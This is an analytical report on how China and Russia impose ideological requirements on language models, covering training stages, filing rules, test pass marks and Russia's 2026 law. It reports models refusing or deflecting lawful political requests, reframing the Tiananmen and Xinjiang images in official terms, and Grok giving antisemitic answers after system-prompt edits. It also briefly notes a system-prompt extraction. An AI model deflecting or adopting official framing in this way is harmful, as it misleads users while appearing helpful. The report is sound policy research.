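# State-mandated ideological requirements in Chinese and Russian language models

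## Value specifications and the points where a state can shape them

Some governments require the language models offered to their public (the
 programs behind services such as ChatGPT) to conform to official political or moral values. China has had such rules since 2023, and Russia passed its first such law in July 2026. Two replies from Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, show how such values may appear to a user. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi to help an ordinary citizen organise a lawful and peaceful petition about campaign-finance rules, changing only the cities and the name of the government between requests. For Ottawa and Calgary, Kimi offered "a practical framework" and set out a plan. For Dalian and Xiamen, it gave no plan, but replied that citizens in China "have the right to express their opinions" in accordance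 with the law and pointed the user towards officially approved channels.

The reply fits a wider pattern, in which Kimi refused 84.7% of political requests about China and 11.1% of the same requests set in foreign democracies. The experiment cannot show that Chinese law caused the difference, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that it does. Understanding how a law could have this effect requires knowing how a model acquires its preferences.

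### How a model is made

A language model is a network of simple calculating units. A very large collection of numbers, called weights, determines how strongly each unit acts on the next. The weights start out random, so the model at first produces gibberish.

*Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. The developer's staff first collect the text and remove duplicates and material they consider harmful or worthless. The model then repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts its weights slightly after each poor guess. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which has learned a great deal about the world but is not yet an assistant. It may well continue a question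 with more questions instead of answering it.

*Post-training* is the later training that shapes how the model answers, including which requests it declines. In one common method, developers train the model on sample answers. In another, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Developers can also replace much of the human marking with a list of written principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own drafts. They also use post-training to reward correct answers in mathematics and programming, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains in capability to post-training.

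The developer then puts the finished model into a product. The developer usually places standing instructions, called the "system prompt", before whatever the user types, and the user normally does not see them. The developer may also add a *service filter*, which is software outside the model's weights that blocks or replaces questions or answers.

The last stage is release. Some developers keep the weights private and offer the model only through an app or a paid connection. Others publish an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Liu and colleagues point out that a restriction in the provider's own software applies only to that provider's service. People who download the weights don't get the original service filter or system prompt, but they do get everything the model learned in training, including any restrictions.

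### Every developer specifies values

None of these stages is neutral, because someone has to decide which pages to remove before pretraining, which of two answers to rate higher, and which questions to block. A *value specification* is everything a developer uses to determine how a model should behave and what it should favour: written rules, training examples, instructions and tests. A company that publishes no rules still has a value specification, because the people who rate its model's answers follow instructions or at least their own preferences.

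The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic have both published the written part of their value specifications. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) starts from three goals: to give people useful models, to prevent serious harm, and to maintain the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. The last goal gives a private company's specification a place for whatever the law demands.

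The core of OpenAI's Model Spec is an order of authority for settling conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of businesses that build products on its models, then the user's. Some rules are absolute and others are only defaults. An absolute rule bars the model from helping with a bomb. The policy against abuse is a default that the user can set aside, so a user who asks for a humorous insult should generally get one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also reproduces one of the spec's worked examples, in which a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer provides the plan, while the disapproved one first raises the ethics of selling tobacco. Many thoughtful people would prefer the second answer, so the ranking is a choice of values rather than a judgment of competence.

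OpenAI argues that such choices are necessary because contested questions, unlike mathematical ones, have no objective standard of success. A clever enough model can often do mathematics without detailed rules, but on contested questions "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". OpenAI is an interested party, but its argument that somebody has to choose is hard to fault. The argument does not establish that the choice leaves the model's abilities unchanged.

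Anthropic's equivalent became public by accident. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long text about its own values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text had been used in training, and the company released the full version in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) states its moral ambitions openly, describing a chance to help models "embody the best in humanity". By Willison's count, it is more than ten times as long as the system prompt Anthropic had published for the same model. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document to produce synthetic training examples and to rank responses. Training therefore puts much of what Anthropic wants from the model into its weights before anyone uses it.

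A ministry that writes rules for language models faces the same problems as a developer, because models may not follow the rules and the rules themselves may be flawed. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow its own specification. Training can lag behind revisions, can inadvertently teach behaviour that is inconsistent with the document, and cannot cover every situation. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on cases where two principles conflict, and used the disagreements between models to find contradictions and ambiguities in existing specifications.

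### When the author is a state

The techniques work the same way regardless of whose values they instil. This is the central complaint of *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), which argues that the methods that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre or a political opinion.

An *ideological requirement* is a rule by which a state obliges or induces developers to make a model's output conform to official political or moral values. It differs from an ordinary value specification in that a state writes it, its content is official doctrine, and a penalty or benefit depends on compliance. China's measures of August 2023 are the clearest case. Ball and Hackemann summarize them as requiring generated content to align with "socialist core values" and forbidding, among other things, output "harming the nation's image". A state can also induce compliance,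 for instance by attaching conditions to a legal status, as Russia does with its category of "sovereign" models.

Some attempts to shape a model's answers lack one of these features. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from his company's model, Grok, that he disagreed with, and the model's tone soon shifted. The content was political, but it came from the company's owner, and users who disliked the result could switch to a competitor. A state can pass a law that covers every competitor and ban those that don't comply. A law against bomb-making instructions comes from a state and carries a penalty, but people can see the reason for it without accepting a doctrine. Other cases are harder to classify. Ball and Hackemann also describe pressure from the Trump administration on American companies to drop instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion. Whether that amounts to an ideological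 requirement depends on what the government attaches to compliance.

Even where the law is explicit, the state rarely writes the value specification itself. It sets broad prohibitions, and developers turn them into training examples and lists of blocked terms. If a developer may be penalised for letting a forbidden answer through but loses little by refusing a harmless question, it is safer to refuse too much. Liu and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason Chinese models decline some political criticism unrelated to organising people, though their experiment cannot rule out other explanations, such as the composition of the training text.

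### Four points of entry

Suppose the government of Verania, an invented country, says that an earthquake destroyed the Tolma dam in 1991, while engineers and the families of the dead blame bad concrete. A new law requires every model sold in Verania to respect the official account, and a local developer has to comply.

Before pretraining, the developer could delete every page that contains both "Tolma" and "concrete" and add the government's own histories of the disaster, so that the model is never trained on the dispute. This is the deepest of the available changes, because a model cannot produce information missing from its pretraining unless later training or the user supplies it. It is also by far the most expensive, since it requires building a model from scratch. Such a crude keyword rule would also remove some useful engineering text along with the political material.

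Post-training costs less than pretraining. The developer writes several hundred questions about the dam, pairs each with an answer that mentions only the earthquake, and tells the people who grade the model's answers to penalise any reference to concrete. The model may still contain the engineers' version but have learned not to produce it. Ball and Hackemann regard such changes as persistent but shallower than those made in pretraining, since further training can gradually remove them and a cleverly worded question can bypass them.

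When a requirement arrives at short notice, the developer can add a line to the system prompt, such as an instruction to give the findings of the 1992 state commission whenever somebody asks about Tolma. The change takes little effort, but it stops working when someone runs the weights without that line. It may also have effects its author didn't intend. The shifts in Grok apparently came from edits to its system prompt, and some of those edits, including an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", also triggered antisemitic answers and praise of Hitler.

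A service filter blocks a model's answers without changing the model. The Veranian model writes a full and accurate answer that names the contractor, a separate program detects the forbidden combination of words, and the user sees a stock apology instead. Journalists at the *Financial Times* appear to have seen something like this with the Chinese model Yi-large, when an answer critical of Xi Jinping appeared and was then replaced with a refusal. Ball and Hackemann infer that a filter was the cause, and it is hard to think of a better explanation.

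A developer can use all four. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, attributes restrictions in Chinese models to both training and filtering. An outsider who sees only the final answer can rarely tell which of them was responsible.

### Refusal, deflection and official framing

Suppose a user asks the Veranian model why the Tolma dam failed. The model might respond, "I'm sorry, but I can't discuss the Tolma dam." This is a *refusal*, an explicit statement that the model will not answer or help.

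Or it might say, "The Tolma dam has an important place in our national history. The Ministry of Water publishes reliable information on its website." This is a *deflection*, a reply that withholds the requested help without saying so. The reply sounds helpful, but the user learns nothing about the dam.

A third possible reply is "An exceptionally strong earthquake destroyed the dam in 1991, and the swift response of the authorities saved thousands of lives." This reply uses *official framing*, which means it adopts the state's terms, claims or judgements as its own.

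Official framing is the hardest of these for a user to notice. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, gives the example of a model that describes the famous 1989 photograph of a man facing a column of tanks in Beijing as "a military parade", or detention facilities in Xinjiang as "vocational training centers". After a refusal, the user at least knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but a fluent description gives no such warning. Software that searches answers for phrases of apology will also classify it as normal.

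Researchers classify these forms differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Liu and colleagues count a bare redirection to official channels as a refusal, so their statistics include Kimi's reply about Dalian and Xiamen as a refusal, although it is a deflection as defined above. Yang and colleagues treat deflection as one way an answer can advance the official narrative. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* separates "hard" censorship, meaning outright refusal, from "soft" censorship, which covers evasive replies. A low refusal rate may therefore mean either that a model answers freely or that its evasive replies were not counted as refusals.

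None of these replies proves on its own that a state requirement is at work. A model may refuse because it is cautious about anything that looks political, and it may blame the earthquake because most of what Veranians have written about the dam blames it too. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing replies across models, languages and nearly identical requests.

The Veranian developer would presumably like to change what the model says about one dam and nothing else. This raises the question of *separability*, which is broadly whether a developer can set or change a model's values without changing what the model can do. The word has several senses.

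## China's rules, from the law to the test questions

Unlike the developer in Verania, who had one forbidden subject, a developer in China has a long list. One entry, the ban on content "harming the nation's image", appears at every level from the law to the questions that a developer must put to its model.

The ban appears in Article 4 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven agencies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. Article 4 requires those who provide or use a generative AI service to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendship. Some of these values would be hard to test for in a model, and the article's practical requirements are in the list of banned content that follows. Besides harm to the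 nation's image, the list covers inciting subversion or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangering national security and interests, inciting separatism, undermining national unity and social stability, advocating terrorism or extremism, promoting ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, and "fake and harmful information".

The rest of Article 4 is similar to European Union rules. Providers must take measures against discrimination, respect intellectual property and trade secrets, avoid violating people's privacy or harming their reputation, and try to make their services more transparent and accurate.

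Article 2 of the Interim Measures limits these rules to services for the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and research institutes that build or use models without offering them to that public are exempt. A laboratory can therefore train an unrestricted model and study it indefinitely, and the duties begin when the public gets access. The Measures count paid API access for other companies' software as a service, but they contain no rule about publishing a model's weights.

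Article 17 also requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The Measures define neither phrase, and a chatbot that answers questions on any subject could plausibly fall under both.

Under Article 21, regulators first apply the penalties in other statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where those statutes set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order a correction, and in serious cases suspend the service. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal output to stop it, correct the model by measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. No article sets a penalty for refusing a harmless question.

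### What changed after the draft

The regulator had published a much harsher draft in April 2023. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated it into English as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The draft covered research and development as well as public services. It required a security assessment of every public service, real names from users, and output that was "true and accurate". If a model gave a forbidden answer, the provider had three months to retrain it to prevent a recurrence. Serious violations carried fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which are trivial sums for a company that trains large models.

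The Interim Measures changed or dropped all of these provisions. In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng describe a move from duties of result to duties of conduct. For example, a provider no longer has to guarantee that its training data are accurate, only to take "effective measures" to improve them. They think comments from legal experts and companies such as Baidu and SenseTime influenced several of the revisions. They also count the lack of fines as a relaxation. The Measures themselves set no fines, but the statutes named in Article 21 do. Article 14 still lists retraining as a remedy but no longer sets a deadline for it.

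The rest of the rules shrank between the draft and the final text, but the list of banned political content did not. The final text replaced the draft's ban on content that might "upset economic order or social order" with a more specific ban on harming the nation's image.

### A standard with numbers in it

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, turned broad phrases such as "the nation's image" into a procedure that developers can follow. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003, directed providers to assess their services against its provisions and to submit the report when they file. Its successor is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. The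 "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but the standard's introduction ties it to filing, so a developer that wants to launch has good reason to follow it.

Some of the companies whose models are tested against the 2025 standard helped draft it, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security was also among the drafters.

Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight are violations of the core socialist values and repeat the banned content of Article 4 almost word for word. The second of these covers harm to the national image. Nine risks concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of individuals, including privacy and reputation. The last two are that answers will be grossly wrong or unhelpful in sensitive uses such as medical information.

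The first checks come before training. A developer must sample each data source, which can be a single web domain, before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning that it contains any of the first 29 risks, the developer may not collect anything from that source, including acceptable pages such as a foreign news site's football results. The developer must sample the data again after collection and apply the same limit, then filter whatever remains. The standard also requires developers to combine foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data, but it does not specify a ratio.

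An assessor checks the filtered data by hand and by software. If a collection of a billion documents scores exactly 98% on the software check, it passes with about 20 million offending documents still in it. The rule reduces the amount of forbidden material, but a compliant model may still have been trained on some.

The other tools apply mainly to the model and the service around it. The table gives the minimum sizes and the marks.

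| Check | Minimum size | Required coverage | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items drawn from each type of data | All 31 risks | 96% clean |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type of data | All 31 risks | 98% clean |
| Keyword library | 10,000 entries | 200 for each "values" risk, 100 for each discrimination risk | None |
| Questions that test output | 2,000, of which 1,000 drawn | All 31 risks | 90% of answers clean |
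| Questions the model must refuse | 500, of which 300 drawn | 20 for each "values" and discrimination risk | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500, of which 300 drawn | 20 for each of 13 topics | At most 5% refused |

Developers use keywords to filter training data, monitor what users type and check what the model writes, and they should update the keyword library at least once a week. The question banks need new material every month. Under TC260-003, providers were also to take measures, such as suspending the service, when a user entered three forbidden inputs in a row or five in a day. The 2025 standard lets providers set the number but requires them to announce the rule.

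For the nation's image, the minimum is 200 keywords, 50 questions that test output and 20 questions that the model must refuse. But China's image is also one of the 13 topics on which the model must not refuse questions. The others are the country's political system, beliefs, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Both documents require a model to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to extract illegal content, and to answer all others. Neither document includes sample questions. If somebody asks why China's image abroad has suffered, the developer has to decide whether that belongs with the questions to refuse or the questions to answer, and so fills in part of the value specification that the state left blank.

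### The arithmetic of a pass

Take the bank of questions that the model must refuse. The tester draws 300, and 95% of 300 is 285, so the model passes if it answers no more than 15. Let *q* be the chance that the model answers a question it should have refused. If each question is an independent trial, the chance of a pass is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{15} \binom{300}{k}\, q^{k} (1-q)^{300-k}$$

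which adds up the chances of no slips, one slip, two slips and so on up to fifteen.

| True refusal rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 94% | 28% |
| 95% | 57% |
| 96% | 85% |
| 97% | 98% |

A model whose true rate is exactly 95% makes 15 errors on average, but it may make 13 on one test and 18 on another, so it passes only a little more than half the time. To pass 19 times in 20, it needs a true rate of about 96.7%, assuming the bank is much larger than the sample. With the minimum bank of 500, chance matters less and about 96% is enough. In both cases, a developer with a launch date will aim above the official mark.

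On its own, this test would reward a model for refusing everything. Such a model would score 100% and would also pass the output test, since a bare refusal contains none of the 31 risks. The 5% limit on wrongful refusals is meant to prevent this. A model can refuse up to 15 of the 300 questions and still pass. One with a true wrongful-refusal rate of 5% would pass 57% of the time, so a cautious developer aims for about 3.3%. A model whose true rates are exactly at the limits of both refusal tests would pass both about one time in three.

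The two marks conflict because a model cannot judge perfectly how dangerous a question is. Training it to refuse more readily blocks more of the forbidden questions, but also more of the harmless ones that resemble them. Beyond a certain point, the developer can meet both marks only by teaching the model to tell the two kinds apart more accurately.

However, the developer normally writes both question banks, so it can make the test easy to pass. If the must-refuse questions are crude calls for revolution and the must-answer questions concern the Great Wall and the Spring Festival, almost any model can tell them apart. TC260-003 lets a provider hire an outside firm or assess itself, in which case the legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal side must all sign. The authorities may also use the standard for their own tests, so a sensible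 company would limit how easy it makes the questions.

Missing a mark doesn't necessarily rule a service out either. Under TC260-003, a provider could report that it did not meet a provision, explain what it had done and describe how it planned to conform later. The report would then conclude that the service met the requirements in part. The 2025 standard moved both refusal marks from the main text to an appendix "for reference", but the appendix still classes a model that misses either mark as non-compliant.

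### What the marks do not measure

Both refusal thresholds apply to the average over a whole question bank, so a model can pass while failing every question on one topic. The must-answer bank needs only 20 questions on Chinese history out of 500. A model that refused all 20 and answered everything else would have a wrongful refusal rate of 4% and would pass about 19 times in 20. A model would do just as well on the must-refuse bank if it answered all 20 questions about harming the nation's image and refused the rest.

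The numbers are also a poor measure of whether a model's answers are true. If a model answers a question about China's political system with official framing, it has not refused, and the answer is clean unless the assessor finds one of the listed risks in it. An assessor is unlikely to class the government's own account as false and harmful. The standard requires developers to improve accuracy, which it describes as conformity with "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", but it sets no pass mark for this. The assessor only checks whether the technical documents describe suitable measures.

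The two documents also don't define a refusal. Kimi politely advised a would-be petitioner in Dalian to use official channels, which one assessor might count as an answer and another as a refusal. Liu and colleagues found that Kimi refused 84.7% of political requests about China, but even a model with that refusal rate could still pass, because nothing requires a developer to put such requests in the must-answer bank.

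The ceiling also applies only in the test. Once the service is running, the developer's incentive to refuse too much returns.

### Filing and enforcement

According to Sun and Zeng, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings by early September 2023, less than a month after the Measures took effect. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports a total of 748 services by the end of 2025, 446 of them added that year. In *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, puts the latest total at 1,245 filed services on 31 October 2026, including 133 added in September and October.

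A lighter procedure covers products that only call a model someone else has already filed. Their owners register them with the regulator's local office, and had registered 955 products by the same date, up from 435 at the end of 2025. Each product must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number. These totals count only completed procedures, so they exclude applicants who failed or gave up.

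The regulator also runs periodic campaigns. One that began in April 2025 largely targeted misuse such as deepfakes. By June, officials had handled more than 3,500 violations involving AI products and removed 960,000 pieces of content (Jiang, 2025, *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*).

A second campaign began in April 2026 and dealt more directly with the models themselves. Its first targets included developers who had not filed, weak safety review and filtering, and "data poisoning", the planting of text that corrupts a model trained on it. The regulator's July 2026 statement, which the state news agency Xinhua carried as *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), reports action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products. Officials also had nine open datasets taken down, but the statement does not name them.

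The same statement lists changes at named companies:

- Huawei now checks filings and content labels before it admits an AI product to its app store.
- Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its matching of digital fingerprints, which recognise known content.
- Zhipu built a review model for conversations in which the user's purpose reverses after several turns.
- MiniMax identifies and blocks attempts to write viruses and phishing software.
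- DeepSeek added software that looks for anomalies while it collects and prepares data, so that malicious samples cannot covertly steer the model.

Alibaba's and Zhipu's changes look like service filters, and DeepSeek's comes before training. Huawei's applies at the shop, a point the Veranian example left out. All of this is the regulator's own account, which includes no figures on how well the measures work.

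The second phase turned to what people make with AI. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), another statement from the regulator, credits the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot with strict screening of their source text and limits on forbidden output. It also describes seven kinds of punished conduct, including fake disaster footage, face-swapped celebrities, cartoons that harm children and vulgar rewrites of classic novels. None of them is plainly political dissent. But the regulator chose these cases as public warnings, so they don't reliably show what it removes in private.

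In December 2025 the regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI services, such as companion chatbots. GMT8 Press' *Personified interactive service providers are not allowed to provide user interaction data* (2026) reports that the regulator and four other departments issued the final version on 10 April 2026. The rules require providers to manage safety from deployment to shutdown and restrict the sharing of users' conversations with third parties. The law firm newsletter Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) records that they took effect in July. One of the 133 services filed in September and October was a humanlike AI service.

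### Censorship, safety or both

One can read this system as internet censorship extended to language models, since much of it predates ChatGPT. The phrase "illegal and unhealthy information" comes from earlier rules on online content, and Article 9 of the Interim Measures makes a model's provider responsible as a "producer of online information content", a category from the same rules. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey by a Chinese law firm, traces the filing duty to the 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which already applied to services able to shape opinion or mobilise people. TC260-003 also barred developers from training on any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules, which in effect extended the country's internet firewall to training data. The 2025 standard does not repeat that sentence.

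China's rules can also be read as a general safety regime, with politics as one part of it. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* treats the Measures as risk regulation, with several tiers of duties for providers. Most of the 31 risks have no necessary connection with party doctrine, and many democracies also restrict several of the eight that fall under socialist values, such as terrorism. Under TC260-003, developers were to watch for AI that can deceive humans or copy itself, and for help with biological and chemical weapons. Providers must also let users opt out of having what they type used for training, and where the opt-out is a menu option, it must take no more than four clicks.

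Counting risks makes the second reading look stronger than it is, because the tools do not treat all risks alike. Each "values" risk needs 200 keywords and each discrimination risk needs 100, while privacy, copyright and the remaining risks need none. The bank of questions that a model must refuse doesn't have to cover those remaining risks either. However, the strictest pass mark in the 2025 standard protects privacy. In a sample of 4,000 training items, the data can pass with up to 160 items containing forbidden content, but it fails if even one contains personal information without consent or another legal basis.

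Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated both TC260-003 and the 2025 standard. In its note on the 2025 standard, it doubts that the stricter provisions can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so fast. Its earlier note on TC260-003 describes some of the risks as internationally recognised, but the guidance on China's political system and history as specific to a tightly censored internet.

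In practice, developers hardly make this distinction. They use the same keyword library, annotators and bank of 500 questions to guard against pornography, incitement to terrorism and insults to the nation's image. A model trained on this mixture may well learn one broad tendency to refuse instead of several narrow ones, which would make its political refusals hard to change separately.

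## Russia's rules, and what other states require

Unlike China, Russia does not require developers to satisfy the government before they offer a model to the public. Its first rules were a voluntary code in 2021, and a 2026 law offers benefits to developers whose models conform to official values.

### The code of 2021 and the laws behind it

The Russian *AI Ethics Code* dates from October 2021, about a year before ChatGPT. A group of large companies drew it up with government support. The first signatories included the search company Yandex, the telecoms company MTS, the social network VK and Sber, a state-controlled bank that also develops AI. Hundreds of organisations have joined since. The code asks developers to put human interests first, obey the law, avoid discrimination and assess risks. It also asks them to disclose when people are dealing with a machine in matters that affect their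 rights. Signing is voluntary, and the code sets no penalty for breaking it.

This code seems unlikely to make a model refuse a political question, because it contains no list of forbidden subjects and no test. A developer could cite its principle of avoiding harm to defend a refusal, or its respect for human autonomy to defend an answer. Its request to obey the law probably matters most in practice, because Russian law restricts a good deal of speech.

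In March 2022 Russia made it an offence to "discredit" its armed forces and a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, to spread "knowingly false information" about them. In November 2022 parliament extended a ban on "propaganda" for same-sex relationships from material aimed at children to material for any audience. A 2021 law bans publicly equating the Soviet Union's role in the Second World War with Nazi Germany's. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, can block websites.

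Parliament wrote these laws for people who publish, and it isn't clear who the publisher is when a model writes a sentence for a single user. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, note that developers had to follow content and personal data rules even while AI largely fell outside the state's internet controls. A company would take a considerable risk if its chatbot described the invasion of Ukraine as a crime, but refusing to discuss the war carries little risk. The speech laws are therefore much more likely than the code to cause political refusals. They don't specify which questions a model should refuse, so each company has to guess which answers could get it into trouble.

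### The law of July 2026

The first draft of Russia's AI law, published in March 2026, tried to cover the whole field, including individual rights, liability and intellectual property. Lawyers and businesses criticised it heavily, and it seemed to Kuteynikov and Popovets that several interest groups had each written a part without consulting the others. According to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presidential council of legal experts objected that some provisions contradicted the Civil Code. In June the government replaced the draft with a much narrower bill, which dropped the ban on cross-border AI services and the rules allocating liability for harm.

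Vladimir Putin signed Federal Law No. 243-FZ, *On Support for the Development of AI Technologies in the Russian Federation*, on 26 July 2026. It has only 13 articles and leaves most of the detail to the government. In remarks carried by Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said models must fully correspond to Russian law and traditional values, and that the aim was to give Russian AI "its own color".

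The law covers "large foundation models", which must have at least 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network, mostly its weights), suit many different tasks and serve as a basis for other software. This is a low threshold. Kuteynikov and Popovets contrast it with the European Commission's guidelines, which use 10²³ calculations during training as a sign that a model is general-purpose. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations at six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of text fragments in the training data. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 2 trillion fragments, that gives

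$$6 \times 10^{9} \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 1.2 \times 10^{22}$$

which is about an eighth of the European figure. Such a model can run on an ordinary laptop.

The low threshold has limited effect because the law's main duties apply to models with one of two voluntary statuses, "sovereign" or "national". Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) lists the conditions for either status. The developer must be a Russian company in which the state, or a Russian citizen with no other citizenship, controls more than half the votes. The model must process requests and store data in Russian data centres that belong to a Russian entity. It also needs official confirmation that it complies with Russian legislation and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

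The statuses differ in how much of the model may come from abroad:

| | Sovereign | National |
|---|---|---|
| Development | By the Russian developer at every stage | Russian developer determines the "essential characteristics" |
| Foreign components | Not allowed | Allowed under an open-source licence, including whole models |
| Repeating the training | Developer must be able to repeat all of it | No such condition |
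| Computing power, in the draft rules | At least 4 exaflops per cluster | At least 1 exaflop per cluster |

An exaflop is a quintillion (10¹⁸) calculations a second. The figures come from draft rules the digital ministry published in November, as reported in Коммерсантъ's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей* (2026).

The law took effect on 1 September 2026, but its provisions on the two statuses take effect on 1 March 2027. From that date the government can also reserve certain uses for sovereign and national models. Existing systems are exempt until 1 September 2032 only from the duty to use an approved model, as Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, though some accounts describe them simply as exempt. For example, if a ministry's help desk already runs on an unapproved model in a Moscow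 data centre on 1 March 2027, it can continue until 2032 even if the government reserves that use. A developer that applies for a status must still pass the values check.

If a Russian model refused a question in 2025, the 2026 law cannot be the reason, but the developer may have been following the speech laws or anticipating what the state would want.

### What a developer gains

Developers do not have to apply for a status. Thotahewage and Tarasenko point out that the law does not ban other models, including foreign ones such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. A developer with a status can receive support, which may include money, property and guarantees, and can train its model on data from government information systems. Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026) reports that the draft rules would also let a developer request datasets not yet in any official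 catalogue, although personal data and legally protected secrets would be unavailable.

The law also gives these developers a copyright exception that lets them train a sovereign or national model on any work they have obtained lawfully or that is publicly available without technical barriers. Denuo expects this use to be free. Because pretraining requires so much text, the exception could be worth more than a grant.

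The largest potential benefit is a protected market. The law's explanatory note mentions government information systems as the main area where the state may require approved models, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the list of such areas could grow. If it included banks or hospitals, a developer without a status would lose those customers, so a condition of support would work much like a licence.

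Applying should cost little compared with training a large model. The ministry estimates, according to Kommersant, that developers will spend 498 million roubles over six years, including on correcting faults and disputing results. Split evenly among the 1,490 developers the ministry says could be affected, that is about 334,000 roubles each, or some $4,000. Far fewer will probably apply, since few Russian companies have an exaflop of computing power, but even a share many times larger would be small beside the cost of training.

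### Chinese weights in Russian products

The less demanding status suits an industry that relies heavily on Chinese models. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro with the weights of Qwen-2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. T-Bank's T-Pro and T-Lite and MTS AI's Cotype also use successive generations of Qwen. A rule that accepted only models made entirely in Russia would have excluded much of the industry.

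Sber says it trains its GigaChat models from scratch, though its engineers say the architecture is modelled on DeepSeek's. Copying a model's weights passes on what it learned, including any restrictions, but copying only its architecture, the arrangement of the network's calculating units, does not. If Sber's account is accurate, GigaChat could in principle qualify as sovereign, while the products that start from Qwen's weights could qualify only as national.

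Alibaba released Qwen-2.5-32B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify the model and sell the result, so it should meet the law's condition on open-source components. The draft rules add that the developer of a national model must control its essential characteristics and be free to retrain it, even if this changes what the model does. Someone who has downloaded the weights can do that without Alibaba's permission.

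Still, this arrangement fits awkwardly with the law's political purpose. TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) quotes Putin's argument that a model trained on "alien values" imperceptibly suggests those values to its users. He concluded that Russia must control the behaviour of its own foundation models. The ownership and data-centre conditions exclude foreigners from the company and its data centres. But a national model may begin with weights that a foreign company trained under another state's rules, and only the values check addresses what those weights contain.

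A Russian product could thus carry two sets of official preferences, one from its Chinese base model and one that its Russian developer added. If the developer retrained the model heavily, very little of the Chinese set could remain. Researchers have to test the models to find out, because they can't tell from the licence or the company's nationality.

### Turning values into a test

The official list of values comes from Putin's Decree No. 809 of November 2022, which names seventeen, including life, dignity, human rights and freedoms, patriotism, service to the Fatherland, a strong family, the priority of the spiritual over the material, mercy, justice, collectivism and historical memory. SecurityLab's *Российским ИИ-моделям придется пройти тест на традиционные ценности ради господдержки* (2026), which relays reporting by the newspaper Vedomosti, says officials saw no need for a separate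 list for AI. It also says the main unsolved problem is turning words such as "justice" and "historical memory" into measurable criteria.

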